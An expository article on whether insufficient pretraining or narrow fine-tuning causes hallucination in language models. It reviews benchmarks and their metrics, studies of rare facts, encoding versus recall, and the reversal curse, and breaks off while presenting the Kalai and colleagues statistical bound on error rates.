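# Under-training, narrow fine-tuning and hallucination in language models

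## What counts as a hallucination, and the ways training can be insufficient

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, adds it to the passage and repeats. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini produce their answers this way, and some of those answers contain errors, such as a wrong date or a citation to a book that doesn't exist, written as fluently as the rest. Researchers call this hallucination, a term that covers any false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. The term comes loosely from psychology, and some researchers dislike it because a program has no perceptions that could go wrong.

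A common explanation for hallucination is insufficient training. The training text may have mentioned a fact too rarely or in too few kinds of examples, or later training on narrow material may have made the model's other answers worse. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) lists rare facts and narrow further training among the causes. Both "insufficient training" and "hallucination" can mean quite different things, so whether the explanation holds depends on which meanings a given experiment uses.

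### How developers make a model, and where facts enter

Pretraining is the first and longest stage. Developers run the model over a very large body of text and, at each position, adjust its weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output) so that the token that really came next becomes a little more probable. Training lowers this quantity, the loss:

loss = − Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

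Here xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model assigned to it given the preceding tokens. No term in the formula depends on whether the text is true. If the training text gives a wrong birthplace, learning the wrong birthplace lowers the loss. The model learns most of what it can state about the world at this stage, and it can learn a fact only from passages that express it, so the number and wording of those passages matter.

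A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. To teach it to answer them, developers use supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example prompts paired with the answers the model should give. Fine-tuning mostly changes the form of the output. It can also add facts, if the example answers contain some that the pretraining text lacked, and it can damage old ones, because it alters the same weights. If every example prompt gets a definite reply, the model gets no training in declining to answer. Alansari and Luqman use the term capability misalignment for training that pushes a model towards definite answers it lacks the knowledge to give.

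Preference tuning comes next, and makes preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate answers. Developers train a second model to predict those ratings, then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Reinforcement learning can also use a reward that a program computes, such as whether the final number in a mathematics problem is right. These stages supply few new facts, because the model writes the text itself and gets back little more than a score. They can shift the choice among answers the model could already give, including the choice between naming a town and saying "I don't know". The direction of the shift depends on the reward, so if raters prefer confident answers, the model will give more of them, including false ones.

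### Four ways to count

The simplest measure of hallucination is wrong answers to closed-book questions, which are factual questions the model must answer from its weights, with no documents supplied. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a widely used set of 4,326 such questions, including who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Each question has a single short answer, and a second language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A wrong answer that begins with "I think" still counts as incorrect. Wei and colleagues estimated the set's error rate at around 3%, and *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) later cut it to 1,000 questions after removing near-duplicates and reconciling conflicting sources.

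A closed-book test checks a model's answer against the facts. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue in *HalluLens* that hallucination should instead be judged against the model's training data and any text the user supplied. In their example, a model whose training text ends in September 2023 is asked at the end of 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, and it names Tokyo. The answer is false, so a closed-book test marks it wrong, but Bang and colleagues do not count it as a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. They do count it as a hallucination if the same model describes the "unique collections" of a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist.

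This second measure, contradiction of the training data, fits the under-training explanation better because it separates facts that were missing from the training data from facts that were there but the model got wrong. It is also much harder to apply, because developers rarely let outsiders search their training data. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that the usual closed-book question sets generally come with no evidence that the training data contained every answer. Researchers therefore rely on Wikipedia, which they assume every large model has trained on. Bang and colleagues generate their questions from it, and Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, keep a question only if a Wikipedia page supports the answer. This makes it likely that the fact appeared in the training data at least once, but doesn't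 show how often or in what words.

Factual forgetting is the loss of an answer that a model once got right. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) uses "hallucination" in this sense, for errors about facts that the model acquired in pretraining. Measuring forgetting requires asking the same questions before and after fine-tuning. Because the score is the difference between the two results, a model that answered every question wrong before fine-tuning would show no forgetting.

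To find unsupported claims in long answers, researchers split a biography or a summary into separate statements and check each against a reference. An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false, because the reference may not cover it. Wei and colleagues used only short answers, partly to avoid this difficulty, and they leave open whether a model that does well on short questions also writes accurate long texts.

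### Making fewer errors by claiming less

Long answers also need two scores, precision and coverage. Precision is the share of an answer's statements that the reference supports. Coverage is the share of the facts a good answer should contain that appear in the answer. If a model writes twenty statements about an obscure chemist and fourteen are right, its precision is 70%. If it keeps only its five safest statements, all of them right, its precision rises to 100%, but the reader loses nine true facts.

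Cheng and colleagues judge separately whether an answer about an image covers the essential facts and whether it contradicts anything known. One description of a painted mural covered every essential fact but still failed, because it said the artist's signature was white when it was black. On the full set, Google's Gemini 3 Pro did better than OpenAI's GPT-5 on coverage (68.4% against 59.9%) but worse on avoiding contradictions (57.3% against 64.7%).

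Abstention, which means declining to answer or saying that one does not know, is the extreme case, because a model that makes no claim cannot make a false one. As Bang and colleagues note, abstention prevents hallucinated content without adding any knowledge. Some 2024 results from Wei and colleagues show how much room there is to reduce wrong answers this way. The models are long out of date, but the arithmetic still applies. The last column, calculated from the figures in that study, gives wrong answers as a share of all the questions the model did not get right.

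| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Correct when attempted | Wrong share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 20.6% | 20.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 90.5% | 0.9% | 8.7% | 99.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 44.5% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 38.0% | 98.4% |

Claude 3 Haiku got fewer questions right than GPT-4o mini but made less than a quarter as many errors. Counting only errors would make it look much better informed. Newer models show the same pattern. On the closed-book part of the test by Cheng and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 answered 57.0% of questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 55.7% correctly. But GPT-5 declined to answer 13.3% of the time, compared with 1.9% for o3, and 64.3% of the answers it gave were right, compared with 58.2% for o3.

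The last column of the table is, near enough, the "hallucination rate" of a widely quoted benchmark that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built for the testing firm Artificial Analysis. With c correct answers, p partly correct, i incorrect and a abstentions, they define three scores:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

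The hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of the denominator, so it can rise even when a model knows more and makes fewer errors. Suppose a model gets 40 questions in 100 right, gets 30 wrong and declines 30. Its rate is 50%. If more training brings it to 60 right, 24 wrong and 16 declined, its rate rises to 60%. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that declined every question would score 0 on the index, enough for fourth place among the 36 models they tested.

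So a drop in the hallucination rate may have little to do with knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026) reports that this Google model had a hallucination rate of 50%, down from 88% for its predecessor, with accuracy about the same at 53%. The rate fell because the model made fewer wrong guesses. On the revised question set of October 2026, described in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy (68%), Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate (4%) and Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score (54).

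### Five meanings of insufficient training

Henrike Osterbaan is an invented Dutch hydrologist, born in Zwolle. A user asks a model where she was born, and it answers "Utrecht". At least five different histories could have led to that answer.

A model asked for a Dutch scientist's birthplace may produce a likely town because its training text mentioned only her work on dykes. More training on the same text would not help. Either someone has to add her birthplace to the training data, or the model has to decline to answer.

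The training text may instead have given the fact once, in a local paper's obituary column. A fact that appears in few documents is a long-tail fact, and one that appears exactly once is a singleton. The information was available, but one obituary may have changed the weights very little compared with the thousands of passages that place other Dutch scientists in Utrecht or Delft.

Training can also be insufficient when a fact appears often but always in the same wording. Suppose a thousand web pages carried the sentence "Henrike Osterbaan was born in Zwolle", all copied from one source. The model completes that sentence perfectly, but fails when asked which hydrologist comes from Zwolle, or when asked in French. Researchers call a fact encoded if the model can complete it in text like the text it learned it from. They reserve recall for producing the fact in answer to a question that is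 worded differently or runs in the other direction. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) takes its title from this difference. An obvious remedy is knowledge augmentation, which means presenting the same fact in several wordings, orders or languages.

In another case, the data stated her birthplace many times and in many ways, but developers stopped training after one pass, while the probability of "Zwolle" was still rising. Or the model had too few weights to store her birthplace along with everything else in the data. I group these cases because the data contained enough information in both, but the model did not learn it. Further passes help the first model but may do little for the second.

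Finally, the model may have correctly answered "Zwolle" every time after pretraining, then started answering "Utrecht" after a water company fine-tuned it on the biographies of its own engineers. Insufficient pretraining doesn't explain this error, and a longer fine-tuning run might well make it worse.

A model gets the same score on a single closed-book test under any of the five histories. To tell them apart, researchers need to search the training data, control how often and in what form each fact appears during a training run, or test the model before fine-tuning.

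### What would count against the explanation

In its strongest form, the explanation is that a model will state a fact correctly if the training text states it often enough and in enough different ways, the model is large enough and trained for long enough, and later fine-tuning doesn't disturb the fact. On this view, false statements occur where one of these conditions fails, and fixing the condition removes them. Alansari and Luqman describe the supposed mechanism for fine-tuning, in which a model trained further on a narrow dataset becomes overly sensitive to its patterns and then gives answers beyond what it has learned when a prompt comes from outside that dataset.

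Stated this broadly, the claim that insufficient training causes hallucination risks being unfalsifiable, because any error can be blamed on insufficient training after the fact. To test it, a researcher must define "enough" training before looking at the model's answers, by counting how many documents state a fact, how many ways they word it, and how many times the model is trained on them. The researcher can then check whether errors fall as those numbers rise.

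The plainest evidence against it would be false answers about facts that the training text stated often and in varied ways, and that the model demonstrably encodes. Errors that grow with exposure would be another kind. Alansari and Luqman give the case of the light bulb: many texts credit the invention to Thomas Edison alone, so a model learns the mistake thoroughly, and more of the same text would only fix it more firmly. (Under the definition of Bang and colleagues this is no hallucination, since the training data support it, so the choice of measure decides whether the case counts at all.)

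A third kind would be a large difference in errors without a matching difference in knowledge. Missing knowledge alone does not explain why a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined. On *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of what models can say about people, places and other entities, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave matching descriptions in 38.80% of cases. Llama hallucinated in 30.00% of cases and Gemma in 58.67%, and nearly all of that gap came from Llama declining more often.

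## Rare facts: how often a fact appears, and whether the model can recall it

A model may not learn where Henrike Osterbaan was born if its training data mentions the fact only once, in an obituary. In 2022 two research groups independently compared how common real facts are with how often models got them right. Those models are now long out of date, but the results are still important evidence that rarity causes errors. A 2026 study of much stronger models also found more errors on rare facts, but it attributed most of these errors to failures to recall facts that the models had encoded.

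### Counting the documents behind a question

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) tested models whose training text is public on two standard sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They counted a training document as relevant to a question if it mentioned both the main entity in the question and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" Earlier work had found that a text naming both the subject and the object of a fact often states the fact.

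A plain text search for "Dante" and "Florence" would miss "Alighieri" and match women named Florence. So the team used entity linking, software that finds names in a text and matches each one to an entry in a reference database. Running it over 2.1 terabytes of text from five collections took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. They then linked the questions and answers in the same way. If a question contained several entities, they kept the one that shared the most documents with the answer. They dropped any question that shared no documents with its answer, since that probably meant a linking mistake, so the study doesn't cover facts that were missing from the training text.

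The counts are rough. The team read one document counted as relevant for each of 300 TriviaQA questions. Of these documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question, 27% contained some useful information, and 40% mentioned both names but didn't help answer it.

Each model saw four worked examples and then the test question, and an answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched an accepted one. Accuracy rose with the number of relevant documents. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion weights, correctly answered 25% of questions with about ten relevant documents and over 55% of those with about ten thousand. Larger models were also more accurate. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B was over four times as accurate as the smallest BLOOM model. The GPT-Neo models showed the same pattern.

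Models don't seem to do worse on rare facts just because the questions are harder. Kandpal and colleagues gave human annotators the relevant Wikipedia text, and the annotators did best on the questions with the fewest documents. Fame alone doesn't explain the pattern either. Among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents that mentioned only one of the two no longer predicted accuracy. For example, a model can be trained on thousands of documents about Dante and still do no better on a question whose answer rarely appears alongside his name.

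### Deleting the documents and training again

An unmeasured factor could explain this correlation, so the team ran an experiment. They trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of web text. Then they grouped TriviaQA questions by document count (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) and drew 100 questions from each group. They deleted every document relevant to any of these questions and trained a second model on what remained. Well-known entities appear in so many documents that this removed about 30% of C4.

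The second model also got 30% fewer training steps, which made it slightly worse at everything, so Kandpal and colleagues compared the two models only on questions whose documents they had deleted. The second model did significantly worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that had had few, and the gap between them was small.

For common facts, this is good evidence that the documents cause the right answers. The evidence is weaker for rare facts, because the first model hardly ever got those right, so accuracy could not fall much. The experiment also compares only the original number of documents with zero. It doesn't show what happens when a fact's count rises from five documents to five hundred, which would be the most important test of the under-training explanation. Later experiments with invented facts do control the number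 of documents.

### Could a larger model close the gap?

On Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose in close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of weights:

accuracy ≈ a + b · log(number of weights)

The fit was very tight (R² = 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect line). Kandpal and colleagues extended the line and estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ weights to match human accuracy, several million times as many as BLOOM-176B has. Their introduction gives 10¹⁵ as an example, a thousand times fewer, so the exact number is unreliable. The BLOOM models span about two and a half powers of ten in size, and the estimate extends the line nearly seven beyond the largest. The human score is also an odd target, since the annotators could read the text and the model had to answer from its weights.

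The researchers didn't expect more data to help much with rare facts. The five text collections came from different sources but agreed closely on which facts were common and which were rare (rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97), so another web crawl would mostly add text about subjects that were already common, such as Dante. They suggested training for more passes over less text, but didn't test it.

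Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, found less benefit from larger models. Instead of counting documents, they used monthly views of a subject's Wikipedia page to estimate how often the web discusses it. Their question set, PopQA, has 14,000 questions of 16 kinds, such as who directed a film or what someone's occupation is. GPT-3 got 35% right overall. On the 4,000 questions about the least-viewed subjects, models with 6 and 20 billion weights scored 15% and 16%, and the much larger GPT-3 scored 19%. Nearly all the improvement from size was on popular subjects. Kandpal and colleagues did see larger models improve on rare facts, but both groups concluded that no practical size would be enough.

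Mallen and colleagues also noticed that some questions are easy to guess. A person's name often gives away their nationality, and a model that always answers "red" to questions about colour will sometimes be right. On questions about countries, accuracy was high and unrelated to popularity. Any test that treats a right answer as proof of a stored fact therefore has to account for guessing.

### Facts that a model encodes but does not recall

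Both studies asked only plain questions, so neither could distinguish facts the model lacked from facts it had stored but failed to produce. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Nitay Calderon and colleagues at Google Research and the Technion tried to separate the two. They took 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles and wrote ten questions about each. They put the questions to 13 models, with and without thinking (text in which a model works towards an answer before giving it), and collected eight responses for each question from each model in each mode, about 4.5 million in all.

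One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band. To find out whether a model encodes it, the researchers give the model the article's opening text and cut it off just before Paterson's name. The model has to continue the text, or, in a second version, answer a question placed at the end of the same passage. The passages run to about 100 words. A model grades each response, and the score for a question q is

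g(q) = correct / (correct + incorrect)

which leaves out partial answers and refusals. These were under 5% of responses. The model encodes the fact if g(q) is above 0.5 on at least one of the two versions.

The test for whether a model knows the fact drops the passage. Two questions ask for the bassist who formed Love and Money, in different words, and two ask for the band that Bobby Paterson formed. The model must score above 0.5 on all four. Combining the two tests gives five profiles:

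- encoding failure: the model neither encodes the fact nor knows it
- recall failure: the model encodes the fact but doesn't know it, even with thinking
- direct recall: the model encodes the fact and knows it without thinking
- recall with thinking: the model encodes the fact but knows it only with thinking
- inference without encoding: the model doesn't encode the fact but gets it right with thinking, perhaps by working it out from other facts or by guessing

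The table gives the results for seven of the models. The last column, calculated from the study's figures, is the share of encoded facts that the model can recall without thinking.

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Inference without encoding | Encoded facts recalled directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 0.3% | 74% |
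| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 0.8% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8% | 17.6% | 56.6% | 17.9% | 1.0% | 61% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 19.6% | 65.7% | 10.3% | 0.3% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 31.6% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 0.5% | 47% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7% | 28.9% | 10.4% | 3.6% | 0.4% | 24% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 6% |

The strongest models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking, they still failed to recall 25–33% of them (26–34% elsewhere in the study). GPT-5.2 encoded slightly fewer facts, but recall failures still made up more than 70% of those it couldn't produce with thinking on.

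Calderon and colleagues conclude that making a model bigger increases what it stores but doesn't necessarily improve its ability to recall it. The last column of the table suggests a milder conclusion, since the share of encoded facts that Gemma models could also recall directly rose from 6% to 47% as the models grew. Recall failures became more common as a share of all facts mostly because the larger models had encoded more facts.

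### The gap between popular and rare facts

The researchers also split the facts by how often people view the Wikipedia page each came from. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of facts from the least-viewed fifth, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones, a gap of 21 points. It therefore encoded and directly recalled about 84% of all the popular facts and 60% of all the rare ones. If it had encoded rare facts at the same rate as popular ones, the 60% would have risen only to 63%.

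In the largest models, then, most of the drop in accuracy on rare facts comes from failing to recall them when answering. The 2022 results had seemed to show that the models never stored these facts. That is still largely true of small models, since Gemma 3 4B shows wide encoding gaps.

Why would rarity hurt recall if the fact is already there? Calderon and colleagues think recall depends on how closely a question resembles the text in which the model met the fact. A popular fact appears in many settings, so some of them are likely to resemble the question. A rare fact may appear in one paragraph, and a bare question has little in common with it. This fits the data, but nobody controlled the settings in this study. (In the experiments with invented biographies described later, researchers did control them, and produced models that had memorised facts no question could extract.)

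Rewording the question had no significant effect in 104 statistical tests, which seems to conflict with that account. The tests compared close paraphrases of Wikipedia's sentences with more conversational versions. Both versions contained the same names, though, and neither contained the surrounding passage. So when a model is asked a plain question, the missing passage may matter more than the change in wording.

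### Why reversed questions fail

Asking for the band instead of the bassist lowered recall in all but one of the 13 models. GPT-5 passed both forward questions on 82.9% of the facts it encoded and both reversed ones on 74%. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) had reported a much larger gap in older models. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", using 30 paraphrases of each fact that all kept the name and description in the same order. When given the description and asked for the name, the largest GPT-3 model was right 96.7% of the time if the training sentences had put the description first, and 0.0% of the time if they had put the name first. In the name-first case, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

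A simple explanation is that models learn to predict text from left to right. Training on a sentence that names Love and Money before Bobby Paterson raises the probability of "Paterson" after text about the band, but doesn't directly raise the probability of "Love and Money" after text about Paterson. Berglund and colleagues found that models easily reverse a fact when it is in their prompt.

"The Reversal Curse" tested other model sizes, a much larger dataset and extra facts stated in both orders, but accuracy in the untrained direction stayed near zero. It also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. The paper suggests this may be because web pages mention Tom Cruise's mother far more often than Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, though this couldn't be checked without the training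 data.

The training objective also matters. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, compared Llama, which predicts text from left to right, with GLM, which learns by filling in blanks. On one test of reversed facts, GLM scored about 80% and Llama 0%. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, report that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare and may hardly ever appear in the opposite order. They trained models on text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and the models became much better at answering reversed questions. This is mixed evidence for the under-training explanation, because the cause is something missing from training, but more copies of the same sentence won't supply it.

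Calderon and colleagues also found that on multiple-choice questions with four options, models did about as well on reversed questions as on forward ones, and nine of the 13 did better on the reversed ones. The researchers argue that a model with no link from the bassist back to the band should fail in either format, so the models must have the link but be unable to use it when they have to produce the name themselves.

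Success on reversed multiple-choice questions is good evidence that the model has stored the fact, but it doesn't show that the model has stored the link in both directions. A reversed question names the bassist and lists the band among its options, so the model can pick the right option using only the association it learned, from band to bassist. The same reasoning may explain why thinking cut GPT-5's gap between forward and reversed questions from 9 points to 2, since a model that first writes down some candidate bands can then check each one in the direction it learned.

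### What thinking recovers

In the models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that they encoded but couldn't recall directly. It recovered at most 20% of the facts they didn't encode. Thinking helped most with rare facts. For example, it raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 points on popular ones.

The size of the effect is surprising because these are one-step facts with nothing to reason out. The thinking models became more consistent, which wouldn't happen if thinking only made their answers more varied and so more likely to include the right one by luck. Luck wouldn't make a model right eight times out of eight. Most of the Gemma models, which had no special training and were only prompted to work step by step, became less consistent. This hints that the training matters but doesn't prove it, because the models differ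 in many other ways.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, likewise found that reasoning helps a model recall facts it otherwise almost never could, partly because the model writes down related facts before answering. When the model invents some of these related facts, its final answer is more likely to be false. Choosing attempts whose intermediate facts were all true improved accuracy.

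Models don't seem to use thinking for recall as well as they could. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), four reasoning models answered closed-book questions with and without an instruction to think step by step. The instruction helped, although such models don't need it for mathematics or programming. Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers then improved recall further. If answering practice that adds no new facts can raise accuracy, some errors that look like missing knowledge have another cause.

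### How well the reinterpretation holds up

The headline figures combine a lenient definition of encoding a fact with a strict definition of knowing it. A model needs to pass only one of two tests to encode a fact, but must pass four out of four to know it. If questions were independent, a model that had a 90% chance of passing each one, with or without the passage, would encode 99% of facts and know 66% of them (0.9⁴), even with no difference between storage and recall. Real questions about the same fact aren't independent, so this example overstates the problem. Still, the quarter to a third of facts that a model "cannot recall" are those where it failed at least one question out of four, and many users would have got the right answer.

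The completion test could also overcount encoded facts, because a model may fill the gap correctly by guessing. A hundred words about a Glasgow rock band rule out many possible answers. The researchers told the model that selected the facts to reject any that a reader could guess. Small models also did poorly on the same passages. Gemma 3 1B, for example, encoded only 14% of the facts, so most answers can't be obvious from the passages. This reduces the concern, but a large model can guess much better because it has more related knowledge. Running the completion test on articles about events after the models' training ended would be a cleaner check, because every correct answer would have to be a guess.

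The evidence from thinking is harder to explain by definitions or guesswork. If "encoded" only meant "easy to guess from the passage", we would have less reason to expect it to predict so well which facts thinking can recover without the passage. This evidence isn't decisive, because easy facts may be easy on every test. Still, it seems safe to accept that large models store many facts they sometimes fail to produce, though the exact split between missing facts and unrecalled ones is much less certain.

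### Facts outside Wikipedia

Wikipedia is about the most favourable place to look for stored facts. Calderon and colleagues chose it partly because developers are likely to give it priority in training, so even small models might encode its facts. Their rare facts come from the opening paragraphs of little-viewed articles. Such a fact might still appear many times in the training text, because page views measure how often people read an article, not how often its facts are repeated elsewhere. So the 95–98% figure doesn't carry over to a fact in a single obituary, a parish newsletter or a company's files, and the researchers warn that their findings may not extend to other sources. The next argument, a statistical one, concerns facts seen only once, which are the facts this test is least likely to include.

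There is some evidence that models also recall rare facts less accurately in medicine. In *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?*, Yi, Lever and colleagues (2025) took facts from SNOMED CT, a database of clinical terms and the relations between them. For each fact, they counted how many documents in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, mentioned both the subject and the object. About 81% of their 28,375 test facts had fewer than ten such documents. On those facts, the accuracy of BioMedLM, a model trained mainly on PubMed, was 22.86% lower in relative terms than on facts with at least a thousand. For the general-purpose Llama 2, the relative drop was 16.86%.

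Those are modest drops for a hundredfold difference in exposure, and rarity may not fully explain them. Rare medical facts often have several correct answers. For example, high blood pressure is associated with heart disease, stroke and kidney disease. If only one of these is marked correct, a model that names another loses the point. Yi and colleagues consider this a key reason for the poor results on rare facts.

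They then used several editing methods to write the missing facts directly into the models' weights. With ROME, the strongest method, models reproduced the inserted fact about 98% of the time, however rare it was. When the question was paraphrased, success fell to 68% for the rarest facts and 73% for the most common. So medical facts can also be present in a model without being reliably available. But editing is very different from pretraining, and this test can't show how many rare medical facts the models had already stored. For facts outside Wikipedia, no comparable test has yet distinguished the facts strong models lack from those they have stored but fail to recall.

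### Word counts as a warning sign

If exposure matters this much, counts from the training text might help identify answers that are likely to be false. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*. They indexed the 1.3 trillion tokens used to train the RedPajama models and counted how often short token sequences from each question and each generated answer appeared in them. They labelled an answer a hallucination if it did not exactly match an accepted answer or, in a second version, if it overlapped too little with one.

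Each signal's AUROC is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random guessing gets 0.5. On two sets of closed-book questions, counts taken from the question reached about 0.6. The model's confidence, measured as the average log-probability of its answer, did better in every case.

One reason for the weak signal is that the counts measure phrases rather than facts. Common words can raise a question's score even if no document contains the answer. Kandpal and colleagues had already found that counting only the question's entity stops working for rare facts, because recall depends on the question and answer appearing together. Ordinary phrases can also be missing from the training text. In one question set, 21% of four-token sequences and 44% of five-token sequences never appeared there. One missing phrase was "asked king to send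 him". A model can learn a fact from a differently worded sentence, which an exact search won't find.

Counts taken from the answer had a different problem, since a higher count didn't always mean the answer was more likely to be right. It did among less frequent answers, but very frequent ones were often wrong because they were stock phrases.

Adding the counts to the model's confidence helped somewhat. On TriviaQA, a small decision tree separated right answers from wrong ones 78.1% of the time with the counts and 77.3% without them. On the harder NQ-Open set, the counts raised this from 58.8% to 72.7%, though results there varied a lot between runs, and a simple cut-off on confidence alone had reached 64.2%. Part of that gain came from spotting outputs in which the model had printed the label that opens a new question instead of answering. Catching this formatting failure is useful, but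 it has little to do with how often the training text stated a fact.

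## The statistical argument that facts seen once will produce errors

The number of singletons, or facts seen only once, can be used to estimate how often a model will be wrong overall, although word counts are a weak guide to whether one particular answer is true. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) uses the singleton count to prove a lower limit on the error rate of a pretrained model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the proof to models that answer questions and adds an argument about why the errors persist after later training.

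### Estimating what the data left out

The estimate goes back to Alan Turing, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. Draw n statements at random from some source, and ask how likely the next one is to state a fact that none of the first n did. That probability is the missing mass, and

missing mass ≈ (number of facts that appear exactly once) / n

If we remove one statement from the sample and treat it as newly drawn, its fact is missing from the rest exactly when the statement was a singleton, meaning its fact appeared only once. The share of singletons is therefore the share of statements that are new relative to the others, and the next statement from the same source should be new about as often. The error of this estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of statements, however common or rare the individual facts are.

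If a million statements of people's birthdays include 200,000 singletons, or facts that appear only once, about one in five further statements from the same source will give a person's birthday that was not in the first million. The number of singletons is therefore used to estimate how much the data left out. The argument holds even if a model gets every singleton right.

### Why a calibrated model makes things up

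Kalai and Vempala consider arbitrary facts, which no one could work out from a rule. Their example is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. They make the conditions as favourable to the model as they can. Every training document is true and contains at most one such fact, the world doesn't change, and the model writes without a prompt.

The argument also depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecast a 30% chance. A language model is calibrated if, for any probability z, the statements it produces with probability z have, on average, probability z in the source of the training data. This is a weak requirement, because even a useless model that gives every possible statement the same probability meets it.

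With 99% probability, their simplest bound is

hallucination rate ≥ singleton share − miscalibration − 300 · (true statements / false statements) − 7/√n

The hallucination rate is the share of the model's statements that are false. Miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities are from calibrated ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The third term is tiny when plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber truths, as in the sandwich example, and the last term accounts for random variation in the sample.

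To see why the bound holds, suppose the next statement drawn from the source has a one-in-five chance of being absent from the training data. A calibrated model has to put roughly a fifth of its probability on statements it has never seen. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of that fifth goes to falsehoods. A model that only repeated its training documents would make no errors, but it would assign zero probability to a fifth of the source's output and so be badly miscalibrated.

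### From writing text to judging it

Kalai and colleagues reach the same result with a more general argument. They compare writing text with an easier task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. Half of the test statements are valid ones drawn from the source, and half are errors drawn at random from the set E of all plausible errors. Any language model can be used for this task by classifying a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the size of E.

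Write A for the set of statements above that threshold, p for probabilities in the source and q for the model's probabilities. The classifier can fail by rejecting a valid statement or by accepting an error. Each kind makes up half the test, so its misclassification rate m satisfies

2m = [1 − p(A)] + |A ∩ E| / |E|

The second term counts accepted errors. The model gives each of them a probability above 1/|E|, so it writes errors of this kind at least that often. For the first term, replace p(A) with q(A), at a cost of δ = |q(A) − p(A)|. Now 1 − q(A) is the probability that the model writes something below the threshold. Some of that is further errors. The rest is valid statements, each with probability at most 1/|E|, so together they come to at most |V|/|E|, where |V| is the number of valid statements. Adding up gives

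error rate ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

No classifier can do much better than a coin toss on the birthdays of people who never appear in the training data, so m is close to 1/2. The model's error rate on those people is then close to 1.

The term δ is a mild form of miscalibration, checked at a single threshold. Kalai and colleagues argue that it should be small after pretraining. If δ were not zero, the model could lower its loss by scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down together, so training that has reached a minimum should already have removed this miscalibration. They also reprint a chart from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which shows that the pretrained model was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam and less so after reinforcement learning. This evidence is only suggestive, because choosing among four letters is much simpler than writing text.

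### Birthdays, with the corrections counted

For arbitrary facts with prompts, the bound becomes

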